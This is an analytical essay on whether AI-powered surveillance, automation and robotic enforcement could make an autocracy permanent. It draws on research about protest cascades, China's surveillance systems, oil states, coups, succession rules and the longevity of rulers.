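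F(S) is what a person gains socially from siding with the opposition, such as company and protection, and it grows with the opposition's size. f(1 − S) is the corresponding gain from siding with the government. N is the satisfaction of acting on one's real opinion. The benefits of a new government don't appear in the formula, because one person's support hardly affects whether one takes power.

As S rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, so people with milder objections start to switch, which raises S further. This is how a government that nearly everyone privately hates can look solid for decades and then collapse in weeks.

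Everybody in this model has a tipping point. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, had already shown how much a crowd's behavior depends on the exact spread of its members' tipping points. Suppose that in a crowd of 100 people, one will riot even if nobody else does, one will riot if one other person does, one needs two others, and so on up to a person who needs 99. The first person starts, each person's joining triggers the next, and all 100 end up rioting. But if the person who needs one other needed two instead, only the first person would riot.

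The two crowds are almost equally angry, so a ruler could not tell them apart even if everyone answered an opinion poll honestly. A small event, such as a rise in the price of bread, could also turn the second crowd into the first by making one person slightly bolder.

### How surveillance could stop a cascade

The police can create the same gap by detaining, before the riot starts, the person who would join only after ten others had. The riot then stops at ten people, because the next person would join only after eleven had.

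Real crowds are harder to stop because many people have the same tipping point. Suppose there are 1,000 people, ten at each level from 0 to 99. To keep the square empty, the police have to find all ten of those who would start on their own. If they miss one, that person goes out, the ten who need one companion follow, and everyone else eventually joins. With a 90% chance of catching each of the ten in time, the police catch them all with probability

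0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

With a 99% chance, this rises to about 0.90. The police also get more than one try, because they can look for the people who would join second, or remove the first protesters before anyone sees them. Fast AI would help with both.

Surveillance can also deter protest without arrests. If people think a camera will identify them, they wait for a larger crowd before joining a protest, so every tipping point rises. Censorship lowers S, the number of people they think also oppose the regime.

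China already had a system for isolating first movers in the 2000s. The Golden Shield Project linked police databases to ticket offices, hotels and internet cafés. According to *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020), when someone on a blacklist of petitioners (people who take complaints to higher authorities) booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey.

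Protesters gain from technology too, because phones and social media make it easier to organise. In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, Dragu and Lupu (2021) built a game-theoretic model in which technology helps both the government and the opposition, and the government can act before a protest begins. They found that new technology may strengthen the autocrat overall.

### What older systems achieved

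In Xu's theory, a ruler who cannot tell dangerous opponents from mildly discontented people has to use welfare and public services to keep the whole population fairly content. Once surveillance identifies the dangerous opponents, arresting them is cheaper than keeping everyone content.

To test this, Xu used the fact that Golden Shield reached China's roughly 3,000 counties at different times. About 40 prefectures had finished the first phase by 2005, and the other 280 finished later. A second phase added street cameras, starting with about 660 pilot counties. Xu compared changes in spending and arrests between counties with and without a finished system, using a list of 4,531 political detentions for the second phase. Surveillance led to more security spending, more arrests of activists, and less spending on welfare and other public goods. The early counties may have differed from the rest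 in other ways, though Xu also ran a version that controlled for each county's repression the year before. The study measures what governments did with surveillance, not whether protest fell.

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched Chinese police purchases of facial-recognition AI with 9,267 reports of local unrest from 2014 to 2020. Police buy more AI after unrest, so a simple comparison would make AI look like a cause of it. To avoid this problem, they used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest. An algorithm searched 18 weather measures, along with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day, for combinations that predicted local unrest. They then tested whether this "protest weather" led to less unrest in places where the police already had more AI.

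An increase of one standard deviation in police AI (roughly a typical difference between places) cut the effect of the weather by a quarter. AI and cameras together cut it by half, while cameras alone had no effect. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments.

This is good evidence that the technology suppresses some unrest, but it has a few weaknesses. The technology was not purchased at random, even though the weather is random. The basic estimate for AI alone falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, but becomes significant after controlling for population. Only about a quarter of the unrest was protests and the rest was demands and threats, so the data include nothing close to a revolt against the regime. Beraja and colleagues don't think China's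 stability has depended mainly on AI so far.

Frantz and colleagues studied whether such tools keep autocracies in power. They scored each autocracy from 2001 to 2017 on its use of six methods, including internet shutdowns and social media monitoring. A one-point increase on their scale, slightly more than a standard deviation, lowered the chance of any protest in a given year by 4 to 6 percentage points from 58%, so most of these regimes would still have faced protests. Governments that used more digital repression also tortured and killed more opponents, presumably because they knew better whom to target.

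The results on survival are weaker. Autocracies that scored one point higher on digital repression had a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, against an average of 3.7%. But when a particular regime increased its digital repression, its risk did not measurably change, and the difference between regimes was not statistically significant under other standard methods. That difference also seems too large to come from preventing protests alone. If protests caused 23% of the collapses, they contributed only about 0.85 points of the yearly risk. Either digital repression also protects rulers from coups and lost elections, or regimes that are stable for other reasons use more of it.

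All these studies describe older technology, because their data end in 2017 or 2020, when the main tools were databases, facial recognition and software that searched for forbidden words. People can get past a list of forbidden words with a pun or a historical allusion, but a language model may well understand the allusion. A dataset that leaked from China in early 2025 contained about 133,000 texts for a language model to screen. They included complaints about corrupt police and the proverb "when the tree falls, the monkeys scatter", about followers deserting a leader who has lost power. The leak shows that somebody was building such a censor, but not that it prevented any protests.

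### What a feared ruler can know

Frightened people tell a ruler what they think the ruler wants to hear. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. The more a ruler represses people, the harder it is to know how much support the regime has. In Kuran's terms, harsher punishment makes more people hide their opinions, so the government can no longer learn anything from an absence of protest. Officials who fear their superiors mislead the ruler further by reporting success.

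Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue that AI makes it harder for autocrats to learn what is happening in their own countries. An AI trained on censored posts and flattering reports will reproduce their distortions. Leaders may trust its output more because it comes from a machine, and act on it, while nobody dares to tell them it is wrong. Democracies have biased data too, but newspapers and elections give them more chances to notice the errors.

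One reply is that AI doesn't have to rely on what people say in public. A woman who praises the leader online may also be moving her savings abroad, watching banned videos and meeting old friends who have been in prison. If an AI can read her messages and follow her phone, it may learn more about her than any informer could. People may also hide less when they don't notice the watching. In a survey experiment with over 500 Chinese students, Xu (2020), in *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance*, found that both kinds of surveillance discouraged civic participation, but that digital surveillance did less harm to trust and to the regime's legitimacy. (Students in an autocracy have some reason to be careful when a survey asks about legitimacy, so the dictator's dilemma affects this evidence too.)

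This reply seems right about active opponents but weaker about everyone else. To learn which habits come before a revolt, an AI needs examples of revolts, and a regime that prevents them has few recent ones. Someone who would join a crowd of 10,000 may never have considered doing so, and so leaves no trace of the intention. People also learn to behave innocently in private once they know their private behaviour counts.

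Even a very accurate system would make too many mistakes to act on every flag safely. Suppose that 100,000 people in a country of a billion adults would start a protest, and that the AI wrongly flags 1% of the others, or about ten million harmless people. The government could quietly hide their posts or refuse to sell them train tickets. Arresting them all would be much riskier, because indiscriminate repression tends to make people angrier, and some of their friends would then be willing to protest even if fewer other people did.

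A better reply to Farrell and colleagues is that preventing revolt does not require governing well. A ruler who is completely wrong about why people are unhappy can still know which of them could organise a march. During the Great Leap Forward, Chinese officials greatly exaggerated their harvests, the state took grain based on their reports, and tens of millions of people starved, but the Communist Party stayed in power.

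Delusion is more dangerous to a regime when it leads to war. Argentina's military government misjudged how Britain would respond to its invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982, lost the war, and was out of power by the end of 1983. An autocracy that had already defeated or outgrown its rivals would have no such war to lose, so it could be wrong about much more without losing power.

Bad government still makes revolt more likely, because it gives more people a reason to rise up first. If surveillance leads rulers to spend less on public services, as Xu found in China, discontent could grow while protest stays rare, and the regime would depend more on surveillance every year.

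### Revolts under heavy surveillance

Frantz and colleagues cite a figure of one spy for every 66 citizens in East Germany. In Leipzig, a few thousand people marched in late September 1989, about 70,000 on 9 October and well over 100,000 a week later. The secret police knew many of the organisers by name, but this was no use against crowds that large unless the government was willing to shoot and its forces were willing to obey.

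China's protests of November 2022 are a more recent test. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes growing repression and mass surveillance as the most significant change in Chinese politics and society between late 2012 and 2020. Nevertheless, on 13 October 2022 Peng Lifa hung banners from a bridge in Beijing, calling for an end to covid lockdowns and for Xi Jinping's removal. The police took him away at once. On 24 November, a fire in a block of flats in Ürümqi killed ten people, and many Chinese believed that lockdown barriers had trapped them. Within three days people were protesting in Shanghai, Beijing, Wuhan, Chengdu and other cities, and at dozens of universities. Some repeated Peng's slogans. Others held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the censors no words to search for. In Shanghai, part of the crowd called on Xi and the Communist Party to step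 down.

The police had quickly isolated a first mover, but his words had already spread. The lockdowns had also angered people across the country, so the fire made many of them bolder at once. The police could not find so many first movers beforehand.

Surveillance was more useful afterwards. The police filled the streets, searched phones for foreign apps and used location data to trace people who had been nearby. The protests faded within days. But the government also gave the protesters much of what they wanted by dropping most covid restrictions on 7 December, so it is hard to tell how much fear helped end the protests. These events are evidence that the surveillance of 2022 could not prevent a nationwide protest, but much weaker evidence about whether it could prevent a revolution, since the government was never close to falling.

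Better AI might have detected the gatherings as they formed and blocked videos of the fire within minutes. It would have had more trouble dealing with a grievance that most of the country had shared for months. A government that foresees such a grievance could remove its cause early, as Beijing could have by lifting the lockdowns in October. That would prevent the revolt, but it would also mean that the public still had some influence on policy.

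### Lower risk and no risk

For an autocracy to be permanent, its yearly risk of collapse must be close to zero, but the studies are about reductions from a much higher level. The table uses the average risk that Frantz and colleagues found, on the assumption that it is constant from year to year.

| Autocracy | Yearly risk | Even chance of lasting | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
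| Average, 2001–2017 | 3.7% | 18 years | 2% |
| Average, but protest never succeeds | 2.8% | 24 years | 6% |
| One more point of digital repression | 2.4% | 29 years | 9% |
| Needed for an even chance of 1,000 years | 0.07% | 1,000 years | 93% |

Even if digital repression causes the whole difference in the third row, which is doubtful, it adds about a decade. To reach the last row, a regime would have to cut its risk to about a fiftieth of the average.

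Frontier AI might reduce the risk from revolt by that much. Suppose a shock big enough to set off a revolution comes once a decade. If surveillance stops 90% of the resulting cascades, the yearly risk from revolt is 1%, and the regime has an even chance of lasting about 70 years. If it stops 99%, the yearly risk is 0.1%, and the regime has an even chance of lasting about 700 years. Whether a dictatorship is long or nearly permanent therefore depends on the rare cases where surveillance fails, and no study has data on those.

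Surveillance failures may also come all at once. After a regime had relied on AI for a century, its people could privately loathe it and hold back from revolt only because they were being watched. If a software fault, a power cut or sabotage switched the system off for a week, and people knew it, revolt would become less risky for all of them at once. Backup systems would make this less likely, but the regime would need them to work every time.

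## What happens when a ruler no longer needs workers, taxpayers or soldiers

A crowd that gets past the surveillance still needs some way to hurt the government. Crowds have usually had several, because rulers depend on their subjects to work, pay taxes, run offices and fight. *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2005) sets out the best-known theory of how this dependence restrains rulers. It divides a country into a small elite and everyone else. An elite in power gets the policies it wants unless the citizens can threaten it with strikes, riots or revolution. If they can, the elite can repress them, make concessions such as redistributing income, or give up power and create a democracy.

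The elite lose less by making concessions than by accepting democracy, but citizens have good reason to distrust concessions. Their chance to revolt usually comes from something temporary, such as a war or a failed harvest, and an elite still in power can break its promises once the danger has passed, so sometimes only a transfer of power is convincing. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) adds that revolt is more likely in a recession, when people give up less by taking part. *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* (Aidt, Leon and colleagues) provides some evidence for the theory. It covers nineteenth-century Europe, Africa, and Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832, and finds that credible threats of revolution systematically led to democratic reform.

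In the simplest version of the model, the elite receives a share θ of national income. A revolution would destroy a share μ of the economy and let the citizens divide the rest, so they gain from it if θ is larger than μ. Revolutions can also fail. If one succeeds with probability q and otherwise leaves the citizens with nothing, they gain on average when

q(1 − μ) > 1 − θ

American workers receive about 60% of national income, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). Suppose a revolution would destroy 20% of the economy, leaving citizens with all the rest if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. Citizens with a 60% share would need better than a 75% chance of success to expect to gain from revolting. If automation cut their share to 5%, a chance of just over 6% would be enough.

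Automation therefore gives people much more reason to revolt, a point that warnings about it tend to pass over. A ruler could deal with this by handing back a quarter of national income, which would raise the required chance to about 38%. But if the ruler can push q close to zero, there is no need to hand back anything. (The model also treats the citizens as a single player, so it leaves out the difficulty of getting the first few people into the street.)

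### What people can withhold

Workers can put pressure on a ruler by stopping production. In August 1980 strikers at the Gdańsk shipyard, joined by workers across Poland, forced a communist government to accept an independent trade union. If machines did all the work, a strike would not reduce output. Partial automation can instead increase workers' leverage, because the few people a factory still needs can each halt far more output.

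A ruler who depends on taxes has a reason to keep people productive. If half the population stops working, a government that gets 80% of its revenue from people's work and spending loses about 40% of its revenue, while one that gets only 10% that way loses about 5%. The longer-term effect may be more important. Schools, roads and honest courts make people richer and so increase what the state can tax, but a state funded by AI profits gets little of this return.

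Officials can quietly resist a ruler by delaying an order, warning its target or applying a harsh rule leniently. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI officials would not take bribes, build their own power bases or object on grounds of conscience, provided that the ruler actually controlled them. The researchers also worry that laws written and interpreted by AI could become too complicated for ordinary people to use against the state.

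Soldiers and police are the last source of leverage, and the most important in a crisis. A government cannot treat them, their families or their hometowns too badly, because they could overthrow it, stand aside while others did, or refuse to shoot protesters. Governments that need mass armies have also had to bargain with the whole population. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, after conscripting millions of them. Robots would end the need for mass armies, and they would have no family among the protesters they were ordered to shoot.

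### Two recent versions of the argument

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of online essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil. Some oil-rich countries neglect their people because the government gets its money from oil. Drago and Laine predict that states and companies that get their income from AI will likewise stop investing in people, leaving them without wages or bargaining power. They expect the effect to be stronger than with oil because AI keeps improving, can replace the people who manage it, and does not run out.

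Drago and Laine say the curse is taking hold when most governments' accounts look more like those of oil states. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Such a shift would be good evidence that a state no longer depends on its people, but poor evidence that it neglects them, since Norway treats its people very well. Drago and Laine attribute this to Norway's strong democratic institutions, which predate its oil, and they expect autocracies to succumb to the curse. An autocracy that funded itself from AI for a generation, faced no threat of revolt and still paid for good schools and hospitals would be evidence against that prediction.

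Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people fairly well today partly because they depend on human participation. They expect this dependence to fade gradually in the economy and culture as well as the state. In the milder outcome, people are comfortable but have little influence, even if they still vote. In the worse one, they may be unable to afford food and land that AI systems can put to more profitable use. This can happen without anyone planning it, because companies and states that keep humans in charge lose to those that don't.

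This account would be less plausible if labour's share of income stayed near 60% even after AI could do most jobs, or if voters or governments slowed automation before people lost their influence. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voters or governments would succeed, because companies that profit from AI would use their wealth to shape policy and public opinion.

The argument applies less well to a victorious autocracy than to the world before its victory. Competition with other states is one of the main pressures to hand decisions to AI, and a state with no rivals would face much less of it. It could keep some inefficient human officials, although it might not want them. Kulveit and colleagues also describe politicians, as well as citizens, losing control of high-level decisions. An autocrat who delegated everything to AI might be safe from revolt but no longer be ruling. That could well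 be permanent, but it would be a different disaster from the lasting autocratic rule that the race argument is about.

### The evidence from oil

Oil states are the closest test available, because many of their governments already collect little tax from their citizens. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997, scoring democracy from 0 to 10 and controlling for income, religion and each state's earlier score. Oil lowered the score of a state as dependent on oil exports as Kuwait or Nigeria by about 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect. Exports of food and other crops did not, which fits the theory, since farming employs many people and sends less of the money straight to the government.

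Ross also tested possible reasons for oil's effect on democracy. States that raised more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes were more democratic. Including taxes in the calculation reduced the effect of oil by 17%, and including military spending, a measure of repression, reduced it by 6%. Taxation and repression, at least as Ross could measure them, therefore account for only a modest part of the effect. The link between taxes and democracy also faded within two or three years.

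In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the finding that resource income makes countries less democratic, known as the resource curse. Because oil countries differ from others in many ways, they followed individual countries over time, with data going back to 1800, and found no curse as each country's resource income grew. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, re-examined the same data and concluded that this might be right for the years before the 1970s, but that there had been a pronounced curse since about 1980. In the 1970s, governments in developing countries took control of oil income that foreign companies had kept. If that explains the change, the effect depends on who gets the money, and an AI industry owned by private or foreign companies would do less to free a ruler from dependence on taxpayers than one the state controlled.

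Later work supports a resource curse, though a more limited one than the phrase suggests. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) reports that 33 of 36 countries had become more democratic ten years after their oil production peaked. Although this is fairly encouraging about oil states, it is rather discouraging about AI, because a dominant autocracy's AI income would have no geological peak.

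Researchers disagree about which threats oil protects a ruler from. Pinckney (2020), in *Curving the resource curse*, found that oil and gas revenue makes major nonviolent campaigns less likely to begin. But Wright, Frantz and Geddes (2015), in *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival*, found that it helps autocracies survive by reducing the risk that a rival autocratic group will oust them, perhaps because it pays for a larger military budget that deters coups. It had little effect on transitions to democracy, according to *How oil helps dictatorships survive*, Good Authority's summary of the same research. Houle (2017), in *A two-step theory and test of the oil curse*, argues that oil has contradictory effects on whether an autocracy falls, but makes democracy less likely to follow if it does.

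On this evidence, income that doesn't come from citizens helps autocrats, but it doesn't make them safe. The analogy with oil also covers only revenue, since rulers with oil income have always still needed police.

### Rich rulers who fell and rich rulers who survived

The table compares four oil-producing autocracies that faced unrest or had reason to expect it.

| Case | Who enforced order | What foreign powers did | Result |
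|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 1978–79 | A large army with many conscripts | Did not intervene by force | The Shah fell |
| Libya, 2011 | Loyal brigades and some foreign fighters, after other units defected | Bombed the government's forces | Gaddafi fell |
| Bahrain, 2011 | Police that included many foreign recruits | Saudi Arabia and the Emirates sent forces to help | The monarchy survived |
| Saudi Arabia, 2011 | Loyal, well-paid forces | Did not intervene | The monarchy survived |

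Oil made the Shah of Iran rich, so he hardly depended on taxpayers, but he still depended heavily on a small group of workers to produce it and on soldiers drawn from the population. In the autumn of 1978, oil workers went on strike and cut production from nearly 6 million barrels a day to well under 2 million. About 37,000 refinery workers took part, roughly one Iranian in a thousand. Many conscripts deserted, and in February 1979 the generals declared the army neutral, which ended the monarchy.

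Gaddafi relied less on conscripts, and his loyal brigades had reached the edge of Benghazi, the rebels' main city, when Western aircraft attacked them in March 2011. Without those airstrikes, he might well have survived. An autocracy that had already beaten every foreign rival would not have to worry about foreign intervention.

The smaller Gulf monarchies are perhaps the best preview of a state that doesn't need its citizens. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work, and citizens pay no income tax. The citizens still get free schools, health care and often well-paid government jobs. Elsewhere in the Gulf, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of extra spending in early 2011, and Kuwait gave every citizen about $3,500. So a ruler who doesn't need people can treat them generously, at least when they are few and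 the money is plentiful. The foreign workers, who are far more numerous and have no political claim on the ruler, get much less.

*The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that shows how much this generosity can vary. From 1995 to 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's ruler did from communist-backed rebels in the province of Dhofar.

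Drago and Laine don't expect the threat of revolt to help people under AI. They argue that a ruler could withdraw any benefits once the danger had passed, and that good enough surveillance and drones would prevent the danger in the first place. Oman is some evidence against the first argument. The Dhofar rebels had lost by 1976, and the government kept improving public services for decades. But Omanis could still protest, and when they did in 2011, the sultan promised 50,000 new jobs. Every existing ruler still faces some threat of revolt, so we can't observe what one would do without it.

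### Soldiers who refuse to shoot

The standard data on whether revolts succeed come from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's book *Why Civil Resistance Works*, which covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Of the mainly nonviolent campaigns, 53% succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan argue that this is partly because far more people will join a peaceful campaign and soldiers are less willing to shoot at it. Campaigns did much better when some of the security forces changed sides. The comparison probably overstates the advantage of nonviolence a little, since people may take up arms mainly where peaceful protest looks hopeless.

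Campaigns have succeeded less often since then. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that under 34% of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, and only 8% of violent ones. Average peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% in the 2010s. Movements also relied more on marches and less on strikes, and governments had learned better ways to divide them. This happened before any government had robot police, so protesters may already have lost some of the leverage that AI threatens.

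Protesters aren't always safe when a commander refuses to act against them. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of China's best armies, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. The government imprisoned him and sent the army in under other officers, along with troops from distant provinces. Bahrain used foreign police and Gaddafi used foreign fighters, who similarly had few ties to the protesters. Robots would have no ties to them at all. Peaceful protesters try to win over the people sent to stop them, but they could not win over a machine unless its makers had trained it to refuse such orders, which an autocrat would be unlikely to request. If nonviolent campaigns have succeeded mainly by winning over enforcers, they could lose most of their advantage over violent ones. Violent campaigns would face machines that don't get tired or frightened.

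Machines without crews still need people. The US Air Force used to estimate that keeping one Predator drone in the air around the clock took about 168 people, including pilots, mechanics and analysts who watched the video. AI could replace the analysts fairly soon, and perhaps the pilots. Replacing the mechanics would take capable robots, and somebody or something would have to repair those too. An automated police force also needs spare parts, chips, electricity and a communications network, and rebels could attack any of them. Someone also has to give the orders, and someone has to maintain the system that controls who can give them.

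As long as people do some of this work, they could strike as the Iranian oil workers did. But a small group is easy to watch and cheap to keep happy. If a robotic police force needed 50,000 technicians, paying each of them $1 million a year would cost $50 billion, or about 0.3% of China's GDP in 2023. Leverage would pass from millions of ordinary people to thousands of specialists and commanders, who might use it to seize power for themselves rather than to win concessions for the public.

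### Unrest before the robots are ready

All this describes a state that has finished automating, but it would have to get through the transition first. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment, including Kulveit and colleagues', treat society as passive. They include the feedback that makes disempowerment worse but leave out the resistance that could slow it down. He expects job losses to produce organised movements against AI, opposed by a bloc of people whose living depends on it. The people losing their jobs this time are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than workers displaced by earlier machines.

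Jedlička's historical examples are less encouraging than his argument. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, but he concedes that the direct effects were often short-lived. However, the British government needed about 12,000 soldiers to deal with the Luddites.

The order in which AI replaces people could make the transition more dangerous for a ruler. Software can take over office work as soon as it is good enough, but a robotic police force has to be manufactured. For some years a state might have huge numbers of unemployed graduates while its police were still human and had relatives among the unemployed. If a fifth of China's roughly 740 million workers lost their jobs, that would be almost 150 million people, compared with about 2 million soldiers.

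A government that saw this coming could pay people off. If AI doubled the size of the economy, half of national income would be enough to keep everyone's income at its old level, and the experience of the Gulf states suggests that people with secure incomes can stay quiet for a long time. The government could also delay automation, and Jedlička thinks the Chinese Communist Party's grip on the economy would help it control the pace of automation and soften the effects. But delay could put a country behind in the race, because rivals may not wait. Anthropic counts political stability during the economic transition as one of four fronts on which the United States and China are competing, so an autocracy that handled a rise in unemployment badly could lose its lead.

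The regime is therefore in the most danger early on, while it still needs human police and has foreign competitors. Mass unemployment makes an autocracy less likely to reach full automation. It offers much less hope to people whose government has already reached it, because they would lack the means to revolt, however strong their reasons.

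## Elite loyalty and succession in an autocracy equipped with AI

A ruler with robot police has less to fear from crowds, but most dictators who lose power by force lose it to their own colleagues. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied how autocrats left office between 1946 and 2008. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) reports that most of the exits he counted were unconstitutional, and that members of the ruling elite organised more than two-thirds of those. Amadori and colleagues note that a state could win the AI race and still be unable to maintain stability at home.

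A coup can remove a ruler without changing much else. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) distinguishes the fall of a leader from the fall of a regime, which it defines as the rules that decide which group supplies the leaders and has a say in policy. When extremists killed President Sadat of Egypt in 1981, another officer from his inner circle took over and the regime survived. Across 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, only about 45% of leadership changes ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy. More than half of the regimes that ended gave way to another autocracy.

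Elite plots are a serious threat to a ruler's chances of staying in power permanently, a smaller threat to the regime's, and an even smaller threat to the permanence of autocracy itself. A plot that leaves the autocracy in place could still matter to foreigners, because the new ruling group might want different things from them.

The risks vary greatly by regime type. In military dictatorships, 16 to 20% of leaders lost power each year, and about 13% of the regimes themselves failed. In monarchies, the figures were about 5% and 2%. Even at 2% a year, a regime has only about a 50% chance of lasting 35 years.

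Losing power is also most dangerous for the rulers who share it least. Geddes and colleagues found that 69% of fallen leaders who had ruled personally, without a strong party or army leadership to restrain them, were exiled, imprisoned or killed. The figure was 37% for leaders of dominant-party regimes. A personal ruler therefore has a strong reason to buy any AI that might keep him in office.

### Generals, ministers and heirs

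A ruler needs other people as soon as the state is too big for his own household to run. He has to give soldiers to generals and informers to police chiefs, who can use them against him. He keeps these people loyal by sharing the state's income, which works as long as they expect the payments to continue, but an old or sick ruler can't promise that they will.

Naming an heir would reassure the elite that their payments will continue after the ruler dies. But the heir gains from the ruler's death, and ambitious officials start to court him, so he soon has both the motive and the means for a coup. Kokkonen and Sundell call this the crown-prince problem. If the ruler names nobody, his colleagues expect a fight when he dies, and one of them may decide to start it early, which Kokkonen and Sundell call the coordination problem.

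Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) give recent examples in *After Putin*. Nursultan Nazarbayev gave up the presidency of Kazakhstan in 2019 after 29 years, picked Kassym-Jomart Tokayev as his successor, and kept control as chair of the Security Council. During mass protests in January 2022, Tokayev forced him out of that job and had the intelligence chief, a Nazarbayev ally, arrested. In Zimbabwe, the army removed Robert Mugabe after he seemed to be preparing his wife to succeed him.

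European monarchies tried several succession rules to address these problems. Kokkonen and Sundell studied 961 monarchs in 42 states between 1000 and 1800. Under primogeniture, the eldest son inherited. Under agnatic seniority, the crown passed to the king's brothers before the next generation. In elective monarchies, nobles chose the monarch, usually from one family. The last column shows the share of monarchs whom domestic opponents overthrew, divided by the average reign, as a rough measure of the yearly risk of overthrow.

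| Rule | Monarchs | Overthrown at home | Average reign | Rough yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 0.7% |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 4% |
| Agnatic seniority | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 6.3% |

A son is usually much younger than his father, so he can wait for the throne longer than a brother of 50 can. Monarchs succeeded by their brothers were about four times as likely to lose the throne as those succeeded by their sons.

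Strong kings may have been the ones able to introduce primogeniture, so the lower risk under primogeniture could be due to their strength rather than the rule. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore compared different periods within the same state, and the risk was still about two-thirds lower under primogeniture than under election. This is fairly good evidence that a clear succession rule helps.

Primogeniture sometimes put children and fools on the throne. Perhaps for this reason, states that used it were more likely to lose their kings to foreign enemies for the first two or three centuries. An autocracy with no foreign rivals would not face that danger, so it could choose the succession rule that was safest for the ruler and put up with incompetent heirs.

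Modern dictators seem to benefit from succession rules too. Frantz and Stein (2017) found in *Countering Coups* that such rules make coup attempts less likely, because some potential plotters do better by waiting their turn. Causation may run partly the other way, with rulers agreeing to name a successor only once they feel safe. Frantz and Stein tried to correct for this statistically, but that is hard to do convincingly when rulers choose their own rules.

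Republics can also pass power from father to son. *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (Brownlee, 2007), a study of 258 autocrats since the Second World War, found that elites accepted a ruler's son when they had no experience of choosing a leader through a party. When the ruler had risen through a party, his successor usually did too. But both kinds of successor start out weak. According to *The rise predicts the fall* (2018), rulers who take office by normal succession are substantially more likely to be ousted than those who have shown their strength by seizing power.

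### When the ruler dies

Most autocracies survive a ruler's natural death in office. Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, by Frantz and Kendall-Taylor, covers all 79 autocrats who died this way between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still intact in 87% of cases after one year and 76% after five, compared with 43% and 32% after other kinds of exit, such as coups, revolts and term limits. The people around a dead ruler usually want to keep their jobs, so they agree on a replacement.

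The comparison somewhat understates how destabilizing a ruler's death is relative to other exits. A revolt often removes the ruler and the regime together, so regimes are bound to fare worse after one. Rulers who died in office had also ruled for 16 years on average, against seven for the rest, and a regime that has kept one ruler in power for 16 years is probably sturdier than most. Still, dictatorships usually survive the dictator's death.

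Surviving one succession is much easier than surviving all of them. When the leader died, 22% of highly personal regimes collapsed, compared with 6% of those with a strong party or another institution to manage the handover. Take the better figure and assume a death every 16 years. The chance of getting through n successions is

0.94ⁿ

which falls to about half after 11 successions, or roughly 180 years, even if nothing else ever threatens the regime. For an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, it would have to survive each succession with a probability of about 99%. Past autocracies have handled succession well enough to last for generations, but the race argument needs something better.

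A regime that outlasts its leader may also soften. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz find that repression tends to ease in the five years after an autocrat leaves, most of all when he had ruled personally for 20 years or more.

### If rulers did not age

An autocracy would have fewer successions if its rulers lived longer. In September 2025 a live microphone in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that the average age of autocrats has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55.

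Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, used data on political leaders to estimate how much longer dictators would stay in power if they stopped ageing. He told 80,000 Hours that the average would rise by only about four years, from roughly 12. Most dictators are removed by the people around them long before old age would end their rule.

That is reassuring about today's average dictator, but the result depends on colleagues remaining as dangerous as they are now. Let h be the yearly risk that somebody ousts the ruler, and T the number of years before age would finish him anyway. His average time in power is then

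(1 − e^(−hT)) / h

With T at 25 years and h at 6.25%, the average reign is 12.6 years. If the ruler never ages, it is 1/h, or 16 years, so this simple model gives nearly the same answer as Sandberg's. If AI cuts the risk of being ousted to 0.5% a year, the average reign becomes 23.5 years for a ruler who ages and 200 years for one who doesn't.

Longer life and better protection would therefore extend a dictator's rule far more together than separately. Bryan Caplan told 80,000 Hours that if Stalin had not aged, he would have had an 80% chance of still ruling Russia about 65 years after he actually died. This implies a yearly risk of losing power of about a third of a percent. The guess is extreme, and Sandberg disagrees with it, but Stalin was not a typical dictator, since he had killed most of the people who could have replaced him.

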